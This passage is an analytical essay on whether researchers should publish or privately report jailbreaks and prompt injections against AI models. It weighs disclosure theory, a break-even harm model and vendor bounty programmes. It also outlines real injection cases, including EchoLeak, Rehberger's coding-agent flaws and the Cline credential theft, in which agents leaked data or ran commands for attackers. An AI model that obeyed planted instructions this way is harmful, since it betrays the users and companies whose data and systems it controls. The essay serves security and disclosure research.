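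Secrecy does make errors harder to catch. Maple and colleagues found that the language models they used as judges tended to mark safe answers as unsafe, and an outsider could check for this only by reading the prompts and answers. Controlled access also favours researchers with good connections. Still, the scientific value of one more published jailbreak may be small. *How (not) to hack AI?* argues that research on worst-case attacks has taken over too much of the literature, with too little thought about whether the jailbreaks it finds are relevant to real safety problems. (Publishing an irrelevant jailbreak wouldn't do much harm either.)

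### Copying and reach

Anyone can paste a published prompt, and people can also build jailbreaks into products for others. Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, reports that a Russian-speaking actor called Trim built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken Claude models. Trim may not have used published prompts, but a similar tool built on one would let customers benefit from it without knowing about it.

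The same prompt may also work on other developers' models. Maple and colleagues took their attacks from published papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so their results give some idea of how well techniques already in circulation work across models. Under attack, the three smaller models gave unsafe answers about 21 percentage points more often, but three of the five larger ones gave fewer, possibly because they recognised the jailbreak or failed to understand the reworked request. A published technique is therefore far from universal, and it seems to work best on small models, which are usually less able to help with anything dangerous.

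### Swire's hidden pits

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), Peter Swire, a law professor who had advised the Clinton White House on privacy, examined when publishing a weakness makes people safer. Programmers like to say that there is no security through obscurity, while a Second World War slogan warned that loose lips sink ships. Swire argued that each is right in different conditions, depending on how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

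| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helps attackers little | Public domain | Open source |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military secrets | Information sharing, as between the FBI and the CIA |

In the 2001 draft *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire argued that computer security differs from military security mainly because attackers can try again. Swire's example is a pit covered with leaves, which may catch the first trespasser, but any survivor can tell others where it is. Secrecy therefore works poorly for firewalls and mass-market software, which attackers can probe repeatedly with little effort. A defender can make secrecy useful again by filling in old pits and digging new ones between attacks. Secrecy also keeps working for hidden cameras, because an attacker can walk past one without noticing it.

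Every attempt to jailbreak a hosted model goes through the developer's servers, so the developer can watch for attacks, close accounts and change its classifiers without telling anyone. Keeping a jailbreak prompt secret therefore probably delays attackers longer than keeping an exploit for packaged software secret. But attackers can make as many attempts as they like on an open-weight model in private, then try whatever works on hosted models.

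Swire concluded that disclosure helps defenders more when there are many third-party users, there is no way to inform only the friendly ones, and nobody has the authority to put the defences in place. Jailbreaks of a hosted model meet none of these conditions. The finder can write to the developer, who can impose the fix. Publishing a jailbreak is therefore close to the military corner of Swire's table. If several developers need the prompt, they can share it among themselves, as the FBI and CIA might.

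Open-weight models do meet the conditions, but publishing a jailbreak may still cause more harm than it prevents, because Swire assumed that the third parties were defenders. A bank running a downloaded model would use the information to protect itself, but a criminal running the same model would not.

Swire posted his paper to the Full Disclosure mailing list, whose members criticized it harshly. Aitel (2004), in *Security & Obscurity*, complained that Swire confused two meanings of "attack". A researcher who "attacks" a program usually studies a copy on his own machine, not somebody else's server, and can rerun it as often as he wants whatever its defences. But Aitel admitted that web applications were one of the few exceptions, because the researcher has no copy. Hosted models are another, so this objection does little to weaken Swire's theory here. Aitel also complained that Swire never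 defined "effective" secrecy, and this criticism still applies. Secrecy that delays attackers by a week may be very effective if the developer needs three days to fix the flaw, but useless if the fix takes a month.

Swire's *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity* (2004) includes a different criticism from Barry Fitzgerald, who thought the original paper misrepresented the open-source side. He said free-software supporters demand disclosure only for programs that are distributed, so that people who receive copies can modify them. On this view, the open-source tradition gives people a claim to information about the open-weight models they download, but little claim to a jailbreak for a hosted model.

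Other readers thought Swire's two scales were hard to use. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) says that defenders can easily underestimate how much attackers learn from each attempt, and that nobody knows how well the underground market spreads information. If attackers already know enough, disclosure adds little danger. Swire agreed that this learning is often hard to estimate, and added that if attackers need only enough information to get started, there is less reason to keep a weakness secret. *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security* (Farber, 2004) carries David Byrden's objection that supporters of disclosure don't want to disclose everything. This matters for jailbreaks because a finder can disclose that a flaw exists and what type it is without publishing the prompt.

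### Why software's habits may not suit AI

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) responds to a debate about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first declined to release in full. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics also drew on that field. One of two students who reproduced the model objected that OpenAI was waiting several months, when software researchers often wait about one. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that people were applying conclusions from software security to AI without checking whether the same conditions held.

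They list the conditions that matter. For attackers, these are whether they would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could apply it. The same questions apply to defenders, but it also matters how many people would work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to spread. Software does well on most of these. Attackers often find flaws for themselves, while vendors can write a patch in weeks, remove the flaw completely and send out the update automatically. (This is rosier than the Cyentia Institute's records of how slowly organisations patch.)

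Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a flaw in physical locks that a computer security researcher published in 2003. He showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one. The only complete fix was to replace the whole lock system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. He had followed the customs of computer security, where a fix is usually cheap.

Jailbreaks of hosted models fall between software flaws and lock flaws in how easily they can be fixed. The developer can change the safeguards for everyone at once, which is even better than an automatic update. But the fix is usually partial, and an attacker can learn to avoid it. Shevlane and Dafoe describe the same problem with Grover, a model that wrote fake news articles. Its creators also built a detector, but the articles that got past it were harder to detect unless the detector could train on many of them.

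Shevlane and Dafoe think publication benefits people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it. Ready-made exploit code extends this zone to script kiddies, who have hardly any skill. A jailbreak prompt extends it even further than a Metasploit module does.

How many attackers a published jailbreak helps depends on how hard jailbreaks are to find. Miessler argues that anyone who wants to attack AI systems on a large scale already knows how to automate it, so skilled attackers learn nothing new from published prompts. That is plausible for weak safeguards, but much less so for classifiers like the ones in Anthropic's bounty experiment, where nobody found a universal jailbreak. As safeguards improve, fewer people can find a jailbreak themselves, so publishing one helps more people.

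Researchers sometimes defend publication by saying that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument and tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is a good rule for colleagues who might all publish, but it doesn't apply if criminals are already trading the prompt, because they have it whatever researchers decide.

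Shevlane and Dafoe call their analysis preliminary, and it covers only security, leaving out benefits of openness such as public scrutiny of AI laboratories. It also predates modern chatbots. They worried mostly about people using AI to exploit society, as when criminals used a cloned voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone. People can't easily stop trusting familiar voices, but a developer can block a jailbreak in days or weeks, so some of Shevlane and Dafoe's pessimism doesn't apply to hosted models.

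### A break-even calculation

A simple model can illustrate how much extra misuse a faster fix is worth. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose an unpublished jailbreak causes one unit of harm per day. If the finder reports it privately, the developer fixes it after T0 days. If the finder publishes it, the developer fixes it after T1 days, but the daily harm is m times as high. After the fix, variants of the jailbreak continue to cause a share v of the daily harm until the system is retired on day L.

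The total harm after a private report is T0 + v(L − T0). After publication it is m × [T1 + v(L − T1)]. Publishing therefore reduces harm only if

m < [T0 + v(L − T0)] / [T1 + v(L − T1)]

Suppose a system is in use for 180 days, and publishing the jailbreak cuts the time to a fix from 60 days to 20 but multiplies the daily harm by m. If the fix is perfect, publishing reduces total harm as long as m is less than 3. If 20% of the daily harm continues after the fix, a private report leads to 84 units of harm and publication to 52 × m, so m must be less than about 1.6. The table gives the limit on m for this and other cases.

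| Case | Perfect fix (v = 0) | 20% of harm survives (v = 0.2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publication cuts the time to a fix from 60 days to 20 | 3 | 1.6 |
| Publication cuts it from 15 days to 5 | 3 | 1.2 |
| The developer never acts on a private report, but fixes a published flaw in 20 days | 9 | 3.5 |
| As in the first case, but half the harm comes from open-weight copies that never get a fix | 1.2 | 1.1 |
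| All the harm comes from open-weight copies that never get a fix | 1 | 1 |

Variants lower the limit so much because of the assumption that publication also multiplies the harm that continues after the fix. If all the extra attackers gave up when the original prompt stopped working, the limit in the first case would be 2.6 instead of 1.6. The true limit is probably between the two, since a blocked prompt still gives people a starting point for variants.

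The case for publication is by far the strongest when the developer never acts, but a finder can't know on the first day whether that will happen. After 60 days of silence from the developer, the system has 120 days left. Publication can then multiply the daily harm by up to 6 before it causes more harm than it prevents if the fix is perfect, or by up to 3 if 20% of the harm survives the fix. These limits are lower than the first-day limits of 9 and 3.5, but they still allow for a large increase in harm after publication.

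For open-weight copies that never get a fix, publication is harmful if it increases misuse at all. If a prompt works equally well on a hosted model and on downloaded copies, the finder has to count the harm from both. In the fourth case, an increase in misuse of about 20% is enough to cancel the benefit, even if the hosted model's fix is perfect.

The main weakness in the argument from pressure is that the finder could instead publish a notice without the prompt. The formula leaves out this option, since it compares publishing the prompt with telling only the developer. If a notice got the flaw fixed in 30 days without increasing misuse, publishing the prompt would save only another ten days. The limit would then be 1.5 with a perfect fix and about 1.2 if 20% of the harm survived.

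### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that somebody is already misusing the jailbreak. If nobody is, the harm before publication is zero, and m is meaningless because multiplying zero by it can't account for any new misuse. In that case, publication can help only by preventing harm from people who would have found the jailbreak later.

The model also gives equal weight to all harms. One person getting serious help with a weapon is far worse than ten people getting a rude poem, and no later fix can undo that help. The model leaves out the benefits to other developers and to researchers, and the inconvenience to legitimate users when a developer rushes out a classifier that blocks too much. It also takes the private fix time as given, but developers may fix private reports sooner if they know that finders will eventually publish. A policy of publishing could therefore do some good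 even when nobody ends up publishing.

The Cyentia Institute's 15-fold difference in attack activity isn't a sound estimate of m. The multiplier m compares harm from the *same* flaw with and without publication, whereas the institute compared detected attacks on different flaws. The true multiplier for software could be well below 15. For a jailbreak, which takes less skill to use, it could be higher or lower.

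*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* comes closer to the right comparison by comparing fully disclosed software flaws with flaws whose disclosure was limited. Attacks on the fully disclosed flaws spread faster, reached more of the target population and were more likely to start soon after the report. This suggests that m is above 1 for software, but the two groups still contain different flaws, and the result doesn't give a value of m for jailbreaks.

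The developer of a hosted model could measure m more directly by counting how often people tried a prompt, or a close variant, in the weeks before and after publication, and how often they got a harmful answer. The count would miss other companies' models and downloaded copies, and the developer would have to separate attackers from curious people repeating what they had read. But AI developers are still in a much better position to measure the effect of publication than software vendors, who usually can't see attacks on their customers' machines.

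## Should prompt injections be kept private until fixed or shared at once?

Unlike jailbreaks, prompt injections mostly threaten the people who use an AI system, including companies that have connected an AI agent to their own files. An agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as sending email or running commands. Telling these people about a flaw can help, because they can often change what their agent is allowed to do. The case for publishing is therefore stronger than for jailbreaks, and some security researchers think keeping injections private makes no sense.

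### Bargury's argument

Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells security for AI agents, put this view in April 2025 in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can fix prompt injection. Whatever an agent can do for its user, it can also do for an attacker who takes control of it, so the risk comes with the design.
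2. Blocking one prompt does little, because another will turn up, often on the same day. A vendor that calls the flaw "fixed" gives its customers false comfort.
3. Customers can't make informed choices about agents without vivid examples of what could go wrong, and vendors won't hold back risky features without public scrutiny.
4. Researchers should therefore treat a successful injection like a piece of malware. They share new malware publicly as soon as they can, and don't report it to Microsoft or Apple as a flaw in the operating system.
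5. Vulnerability disclosure still has a place, but it should concern the agent's architecture (what it reads, which tools it has, what it does without asking) and not a specific prompt.

### The model and the product around it

Recent evidence supports Bargury's claim that models remain susceptible. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found in November that injections from its strongest automated attackers still work on even the most robust models. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on". Neither source proves that a solution is impossible, but an embargo that lasted until models stopped following instructions in planted text would have no end date.

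However, an injection only does harm if the agent that obeys it can do something harmful. Suppose a shop's assistant reads customers' emails and can issue refunds, and somebody finds a wording that makes it refund an order that never existed. The shop can block that wording, but another may still work. If the shop instead requires a member of staff to approve every refund, no injection can trigger one without that approval, even though the model is as susceptible as before. This also removes most of the surviving harm that counted heavily against publication in the break-even calculation for jailbreaks.

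An agent is vulnerable to data theft when it has access to private data, reads text from outsiders and can send data out, a combination that the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) calls the "lethal trifecta". A vendor can prevent the theft by removing any one of the three, without making the model better at spotting injections.

This is the main objection to treating injections as unfixable. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, describe the view that a command which leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model. On that view the vendor should hear about the leak first, as it would with any other leak. (Vendors seem to find this easier to accept for injections than for jailbreaks: Piao and colleagues report that prompt injection was in scope at 71%, and jailbreaking at 27%.)

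Bargury's exception for architecture already covers the refund case, so he disagrees with the objection less than his title suggests. The practical difficulty is that a finder's report usually contains both a path the vendor can close and a prompt that demonstrates it.

Bargury's point about false comfort depends on what the vendor has done. If it has blocked only the reported text, "fixed" is misleading. But a block can also stop variants of an attack. In experiments by Peng and colleagues, a guard retrained on one example of each jailbreak stopped most variants too. It would be unwise to rely on a similar figure here, because those jailbreaks were of known kinds and an attacker who wants one company's files needs only one injection to get through. Still, Bargury offers no evidence that partial blocking makes defenders careless, and a vendor can correct a misleading announcement by stating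 more accurately what it has blocked.

### EchoLeak

The clearest example of a path that the vendor could close is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. An outsider could email an employee, and when the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot would send the outsider private information from the session. According to SecurityWeek's report, *'EchoLeak' AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the employee did not have to click a link or even open the email.

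*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) gives the timeline. Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025, built a working proof of concept and reported it privately. Microsoft began working on a fix in the spring and deployed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft published its advisory and Aim its research on 11 June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw.

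Microsoft's classifier for detecting prompt injections missed this one. Bargury's argument would apply if that had been the whole problem, but the stolen data also had to leave Copilot through ordinary software features, which Microsoft could change. Its patches reportedly also added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside communications in some contexts. Even with these changes, Copilot's model may still obey planted text.

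If Aim had published in January, more than 10,000 businesses might have been exposed until May, with few ways to protect themselves short of switching Copilot off. Reddy and Gujral conclude that coordinated disclosure prevented harm. They are probably right, although nobody can know whether attackers would have used the flaw. The press still covered it widely in June, a few weeks after it had stopped being dangerous, so customers got the demonstration that Bargury thinks they need.

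The embargo also had drawbacks. It lasted far longer than the usual deadlines for software vulnerabilities. Even if Aim's report arrived on the last day of January, CERT/CC's 45 days would have ended on 17 March and Rapid7's 60 days on 1 April, both well before the fix. Other vendors also needed to know about the flaw. Willison had already seen the same kind of leak in a dozen products, and Aim thought its technique might work on AI applications besides Copilot. Anyone building a similar assistant that spring would have benefited from knowing which features to check, even without the email itself.

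### The Month of AI Bugs

EchoLeak is one flaw at a company with a large security department. Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, tested a much wider range of products. In August 2025 he published 29 posts, most of them about AI agents that write and run code. ai-era's *Month of AI Bugs (August 2025)* describes the series as modelled on the Month of Browser Bugs. For that earlier series, H. D. Moore, Metasploit's founder, published a web browser flaw every day in July 2006. Both series published many flaws to show that a whole kind of product was weak.

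Rehberger usually told the vendors first. He gives the dates of his reports in his posts *Claude Code*, *Cursor IDE*, *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* and *AI Kill Chain in Action* (2025). The date of Amazon's fix comes from a bulletin by its cloud division, AWS (2025).

| Product | What an injection could do | Reported in 2025 | Vendor's response | Published |
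| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Send private data to an outsider | 26 May | Fixed by 6 June | 11 August |
| Cursor | Send out secret keys and the assistant's stored notes about its user | 30 June | Resolved on 7 July, released on 29 July | 4 August |
| Amazon Q Developer | Run commands without the developer's approval | 5 July | Approval step released on 17 July | Later in August |
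| Devin (Cognition) | Expose the agent's files to the internet | 6 April | Acknowledged the report, then didn't answer | 8 August |

Three of these vendors had a remedy within two weeks, while Microsoft took about four months. The three changed the product around the model. Rehberger had suggested that Claude Code ask a person before running certain commands it had been running automatically. AWS also made its agent ask for confirmation, and it names that step as the remedy even where the developer couldn't see the injected instructions. So AWS could apparently limit what hidden text did without stopping the model from reading it.

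These products run partly on the developer's own machine, so the dates matter as they do for ordinary patches. Cursor's users had six days to update between the release and Rehberger's post. Claude Code updates itself, so a short gap is less worrying.

The most serious flaw in the series may have been the one in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant owned by Microsoft. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes the result of exploiting it as a full compromise of the developer's machine. MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), the public record for the flaw, lists an official fix. It also includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which had recorded no exploitation as of 13 August, the day after Rehberger's post. One day is too short to tell whether publishing did any harm.

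Other vendors did much worse. Halfway through the month, Willison (2025) wrote in *The Summer of Johann* that an alarming number of the flaws were still open after the 90 or 120 days Rehberger had allowed. Rehberger's site for the series, *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), states that vendors had fixed many of the flaws and that he wanted to expose those that didn't respond. His closing post, *Wrap Up*, lists the products but doesn't count the fixes, so it gives no basis for a success rate.

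Willison thought that most of the unfixed flaws couldn't be fixed without making the tool much less useful, and that some of these systems were "simply insecure as designed". Bargury's argument is most persuasive here. If a vendor has decided to accept a risk on its customers' behalf, more secrecy won't produce a patch, and the customers are entitled to know what the agent can do to them and which setting, if any, would prevent it. This is mostly information about architecture, so a finder can give it without including a ready-to-paste prompt, although some readers will then doubt that the danger is real.

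Fixing attack paths one at a time doesn't close them all either. In December, The Hacker News (2025) reported that researchers had found more than 30 further flaws in AI coding tools, through different routes from the earlier ones. This fits Bargury's view that the problem is in the design. Still, few people think patching individual buffer overflows is pointless, even though software vendors have done it for decades and new ones keep appearing.

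### Are injections like malware?

Bargury qualifies his comparison with malware by writing that researchers publicly share a new piece of malware, "or rather its hash". A hash is a short code computed from a file. A security product can check the hash of every file it scans against a list of known malware, but nobody can rebuild the malware from the hash. Publishing a hash therefore helps defenders while giving attackers almost no help. VirusTotal, the pooling service that Bargury mentions, lets anyone look up a hash but restricts who can download the files.

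Hashes are less useful for detecting prompt injections than for detecting malware. A list of hashes would catch only exact copies, since changing one comma changes the hash, and rewording a sentence is much less work than rebuilding a program. To help anyone recognise variants, the finder has to share the attack text itself, or at least enough of it to show the pattern. Taken literally, the malware comparison supports sharing samples among people who build detections, but doesn't obviously support posting them publicly.

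The comparison also works better for injections that criminals are already using. Malware researchers mostly share samples they have found in circulation, which attackers already have, whereas an injection that a researcher has just written is new to everybody. When a defender finds an injection planted on a real website, the case for sharing it at once is much stronger, and the benefit could be large. Khodayari and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found that most of the injections on web pages came from a small set of recurring templates, which a shared list should be good at catching.

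The list also helps only if someone can use it. A laptop owner can install an antivirus program without asking Microsoft, but a company that rents a hosted assistant may have no way to run its own filter on incoming email before the assistant reads it. In that case, only the vendor can act on the list.

### What deployers can do

Many companies do have that control. A deployer chooses which documents its agent can read, which tools it can use and which actions need a person's approval, and these choices vary between deployers. The AI developer can't test all the combinations and often can't see them. Deployers, like Metasploit's users, therefore have to find out whether a general flaw affects their own systems.

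Deployers can apply remedies without waiting for a better model. They can remove tools an agent doesn't need, so that one that sorts incoming messages can't also run programs. They can also require approval for payments, outgoing messages and changes to files, and keep the setting that controls approval where the agent can't change it. People who see forty approval requests a day soon stop reading them, so approval probably works best for a few serious actions.

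Deployers can also test an agent by planting a harmless instruction in one of their own documents and seeing whether the agent obeys. On present evidence it sometimes will, but obedience alone is a poor measure of the danger. The deployer then has to find out whether the agent can reach confidential files in the same session, and whether anything can leave the company without a person noticing. The answers help identify something the deployer can change.

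Public tools already help with the testing. NVIDIA's garak is a free, open-source scanner that sends a language model or application a large collection of known attacks, including jailbreaks and prompt injections. It repeats each attack because the answers vary, checks the replies with automatic detectors, and reports a failure rate for each kind of attack. Microsoft's PyRIT, released in 2024, is more of a toolkit for building tests. The tester gives it a target and a goal, and it can reword prompts in many ways, use a second model to converse with the target, and score the results. It can also plant instructions in material the target will read, which is the test that matters for prompt injection.

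garak is mostly a collection of working attacks, and PyRIT can generate new ones. Deployers and attackers can both download these tools, as with Metasploit, so deployers still have something to test with if a finder withholds one more injection. A new example adds little for most deployers unless it reaches a kind of path that the existing tests don't cover. In that case, a description of the path would let the tools' maintainers write a test with a harmless payload.

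These tools mainly measure how often attacks on a model succeed. A deployer whose agent fails 3% of garak's injection tests still has to work out how much damage one of those failures would do. Metasploit's users see the damage more directly when an exploit opens a shell on their server.

### Reuse of published injections

There is little evidence from 2026, but most of it suggests that attackers have rarely copied injections from researchers' blogs so far. If they copied them routinely, the case for withholding the text would be much stronger.

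In the largest search, reported in April, Google looked for phrases typical of injections in a public archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month. It used its Gemini model to assess whether each phrase was out of place on its page, then checked the results by hand. Most of the early matches were harmless pages that discussed or taught prompt injection. Most of the real injections were pranks, attempts to make AI assistants promote a business, or attempts to keep AI systems away from a site. A few were crude attempts to steal data or delete files. Google did not see significant use of the data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025.

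That is reassuring, but the search had large gaps. The archive leaves out most social media and can't include private email, which is how an attack like EchoLeak would arrive. Searching for typical phrases is also more likely to catch unskilled attackers, since a careful one would avoid them. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, from a low base, and Google expects attacks to grow in both number and sophistication. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes similar findings that the security company Forcepoint published in the same week. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, had meanwhile seen its first case of an injection meant to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer.

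Attackers might also ignore the 2025 prompts because vendors had closed several of the paths before the researchers published, so copying the text would have achieved nothing. To that extent, the lack of copying is evidence that coordinated disclosure worked, but only weak evidence about what would happen if researchers published at once.

One case from 2026 does involve copying. Cline is an open-source coding assistant with millions of users. In December 2025 its developers set up an AI agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to sort problem reports anyone could post on the project's page. Adnan Khan (2026) explains in *Clinejection* that an attacker could use an injection in such a report to steal the credentials Cline used to release new versions, and then send malicious software to everyone who installed an update.

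Khan reported this privately on 1 January 2026 and tried three more times to get an answer. He published on 9 February, after 39 days. Cline removed the vulnerable agent about half an hour later and admitted that its slow response had been unacceptable. It also tried to cancel the exposed credentials but deleted the wrong one. On 17 February somebody used the credential that still worked to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, which installed a second AI agent on users' machines. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a copy of the advisory, confirms that the release used a compromised credential. The release stayed up for about eight hours and was downloaded around 4,000 times, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026).

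In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), Bargury, who investigated with the help of an AI tool, traced the attack to an injection that an unknown person had posted in late January. That was almost two weeks before Khan's article, so the article did not prompt the injection. Khan had tested his injections on a public copy of Cline's project, and Bargury concludes that the attacker probably found them there. The added software was a legitimate program, and the same account had been testing another company's systems, so Bargury thinks the attacker was more likely demonstrating the flaw than running a criminal campaign.

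Someone who was apparently watching the finder's account copied the injection within four weeks of its appearance in public, although nobody had advertised it. This counts against sharing working text at once, and shows how easily an embargo can leak. But the private report achieved nothing for 39 days, while the public one got the agent removed within the hour. A short notice could have included Khan's advice to Cline, which was to give the agent permission to read files and little else, and to keep the credentials for test versions separate from those for real releases. Neither step depends on Claude resisting the injection, and publishing them would not have given an attacker the words to use.

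Other vendors have made Cline's mistake too. In April 2026, the researcher Aonan Guan and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University showed that one injection could make coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub reveal secrets, according to OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*. When several vendors' products share a flaw, the finder has to bring all the vendors into the embargo or accept that it will protect only some of the people at risk.

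## What happens now when a researcher reports or publishes a jailbreak?

Whether a developer wants to hear about a jailbreak depends on the company and on what the jailbreak gets the model to do. Google offers researchers a feedback button. A researcher who makes Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 help with hacking can report it through an open programme and publish later. One who makes it help with a biological weapon can email Anthropic, or can apply to join a private programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to reveal what they find.

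### How many companies accept reports

In 2025 Piao and colleagues studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, drawn from the market research company Gartner's product lists for nine categories of AI product. They searched the vendors' websites, the main bug bounty platforms and the wider web for any way to report a flaw, and found none for 96 vendors (36%). Another 40% paid for reports, 16% accepted them without paying, and the rest gave little more than a contact address. Only 48 vendors (18%) explicitly mentioned AI flaws.

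The 36% figure is too pessimistic for chatbot developers. Many companies in the sample sell tools for data science and machine learning, and 68% of those had no channel, compared with 8% of the companies that provide AI models. But a company with a channel may still refuse jailbreak reports. The policies mentioned jailbreaking only 11 times, three times to accept such reports and eight times to exclude them. The 27% acceptance rate is therefore based on only three companies, and it would have been 36% if one of the eight exclusions had been an acceptance.

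Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 recorded incidents involving these vendors. Most concerned what an AI system had said or shown people, while the policies concentrated on technical flaws such as unauthorised access to data. Journalists, users and researchers submitted the incidents to a public database, so it probably contains more cases of offensive chatbots than of unpublicised data leaks. Even so, vendors seem least willing to take reports about the failures that the public notices most.

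### Where a report can go

The study's data end in August 2025, and several companies have since changed their arrangements. These are the main routes for reporting a jailbreak to four of the largest developers.

| Route | Who can use it | Payment | Publishing the jailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Accepted applicants | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | Participants sign an NDA |
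| Anthropic's weapons bounty | Accepted applicants | Up to $25,000 in a 2025 round | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic's cyber programme for Fable 5 | Anyone | None | Allowed, once the finder and Anthropic agree on the timing |
| Email to Anthropic | Anyone | None promised | No NDA to sign |
| Google's feedback buttons | Any user | None | No NDA to sign |
| Email to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Anyone | None promised | No NDA to sign |

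In March OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could cause real harm but aren't conventional security vulnerabilities. It pays for prompt injections that hijack a user's agent if they work at least half the time. This is a high bar, since an attacker who sent an injection with a 5% success rate to 1,000 agents would expect to hijack about 50 of them. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a specific remedy.

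OpenAI handles the most dangerous jailbreaks in private. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person who found a single prompt that made the model answer five biosafety questions from a new chat without triggering moderation. An NDA covered every prompt, answer, finding and message. In July OpenAI (2026) made the programme ongoing, extended it to GPT-5.6 and doubled the reward. Applicants submit their name, affiliation and experience, and sign an NDA if accepted.

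In a similar programme, described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), Anthropic invited researchers to attack classifiers it had not yet released. It offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When that round ended in May 2025, participants moved to another invitation-only programme, for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks found on social media and other public sites, if the jailbreaks drew out information about biological threats.

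The terms for hacking are much looser. After the US government suspended Fable 5 over Amazon's report, Anthropic opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks of that model on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that the programme requires no NDA, offers no payment, and lets researchers tell other affected developers and eventually the public. Rich Barton-Cooper works at MATS Research, an AI safety non-profit, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, another non-profit, which tests models for developers and governments. They think Anthropic is more open about hacking than about weapons because the suspension gave it a strong incentive to show it had a credible process.

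That is plausible, given the timing, but cybersecurity also differs from biological weapons. It already had customs for publishing flaws, and the owner of a vulnerable server can patch it after a leak, whereas no similar fix would protect the public from a biological weapon. This justifies more secrecy about weapons, but it doesn't explain why people must apply to use the paid channel.

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes adversarial testing of its models but invites people to report jailbreaks by email, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave go too far when they say that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak for such weapons. The rules that Anthropic published in May 2026 for its ordinary bug bounty also exclude this testing and invite reports by email, but they give a different address. Longpre and colleagues found that developers often have two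 or three addresses for different kinds of report, which confuses people.

Researchers who report a jailbreak by email also get fewer assurances. Anthropic promises to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days and not to take legal action against researchers who follow its policy. But the policy excludes adversarial testing, so someone who emails a jailbreak can't be sure that either promise applies. The legal risk is real because testing a model for harmful answers usually breaks the developer's terms of use.

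### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

Google started a separate reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, it pays for attacks that change a victim's account or leak private data, but not for jailbreaks. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* also exclude getting an AI product to answer a harmful question when the answer is already online. Google wants people to report jailbreaks through the feedback features in its products instead.

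Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these features. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and mark it as "Offensive/Unsafe", but gets no acknowledgement and can't find out whether Google has acted. A separate form for reporting illegal content carries a warning that filling it in doesn't guarantee any action. Both are for complaints about a particular answer and have no place to explain the method that produced it, which is what a developer most needs to know.

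Meta excludes jailbreaks too, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. SpaceXAI leaves them out of its bounty, but the contact file on xAI's website lists an address for reporting jailbreaks and prompt injections to the company's AI safety team. The file was due to expire in June 2026.

Barton-Cooper used that address in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. He included screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, among them redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, although xAI promises on its *Trust & Safety* page to "take every report seriously".

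One unanswered email isn't enough to judge how a company treats reports, and xAI may have fixed the flaw without telling Barton-Cooper. But a finder who gets no reply can't know whether the jailbreak still works and publishing would expose it. When a software vendor doesn't respond, Rapid7's policy is to bring in CERT/CC after 15 days. Barton-Cooper had no comparable organisation to follow up with a developer about a jailbreak.

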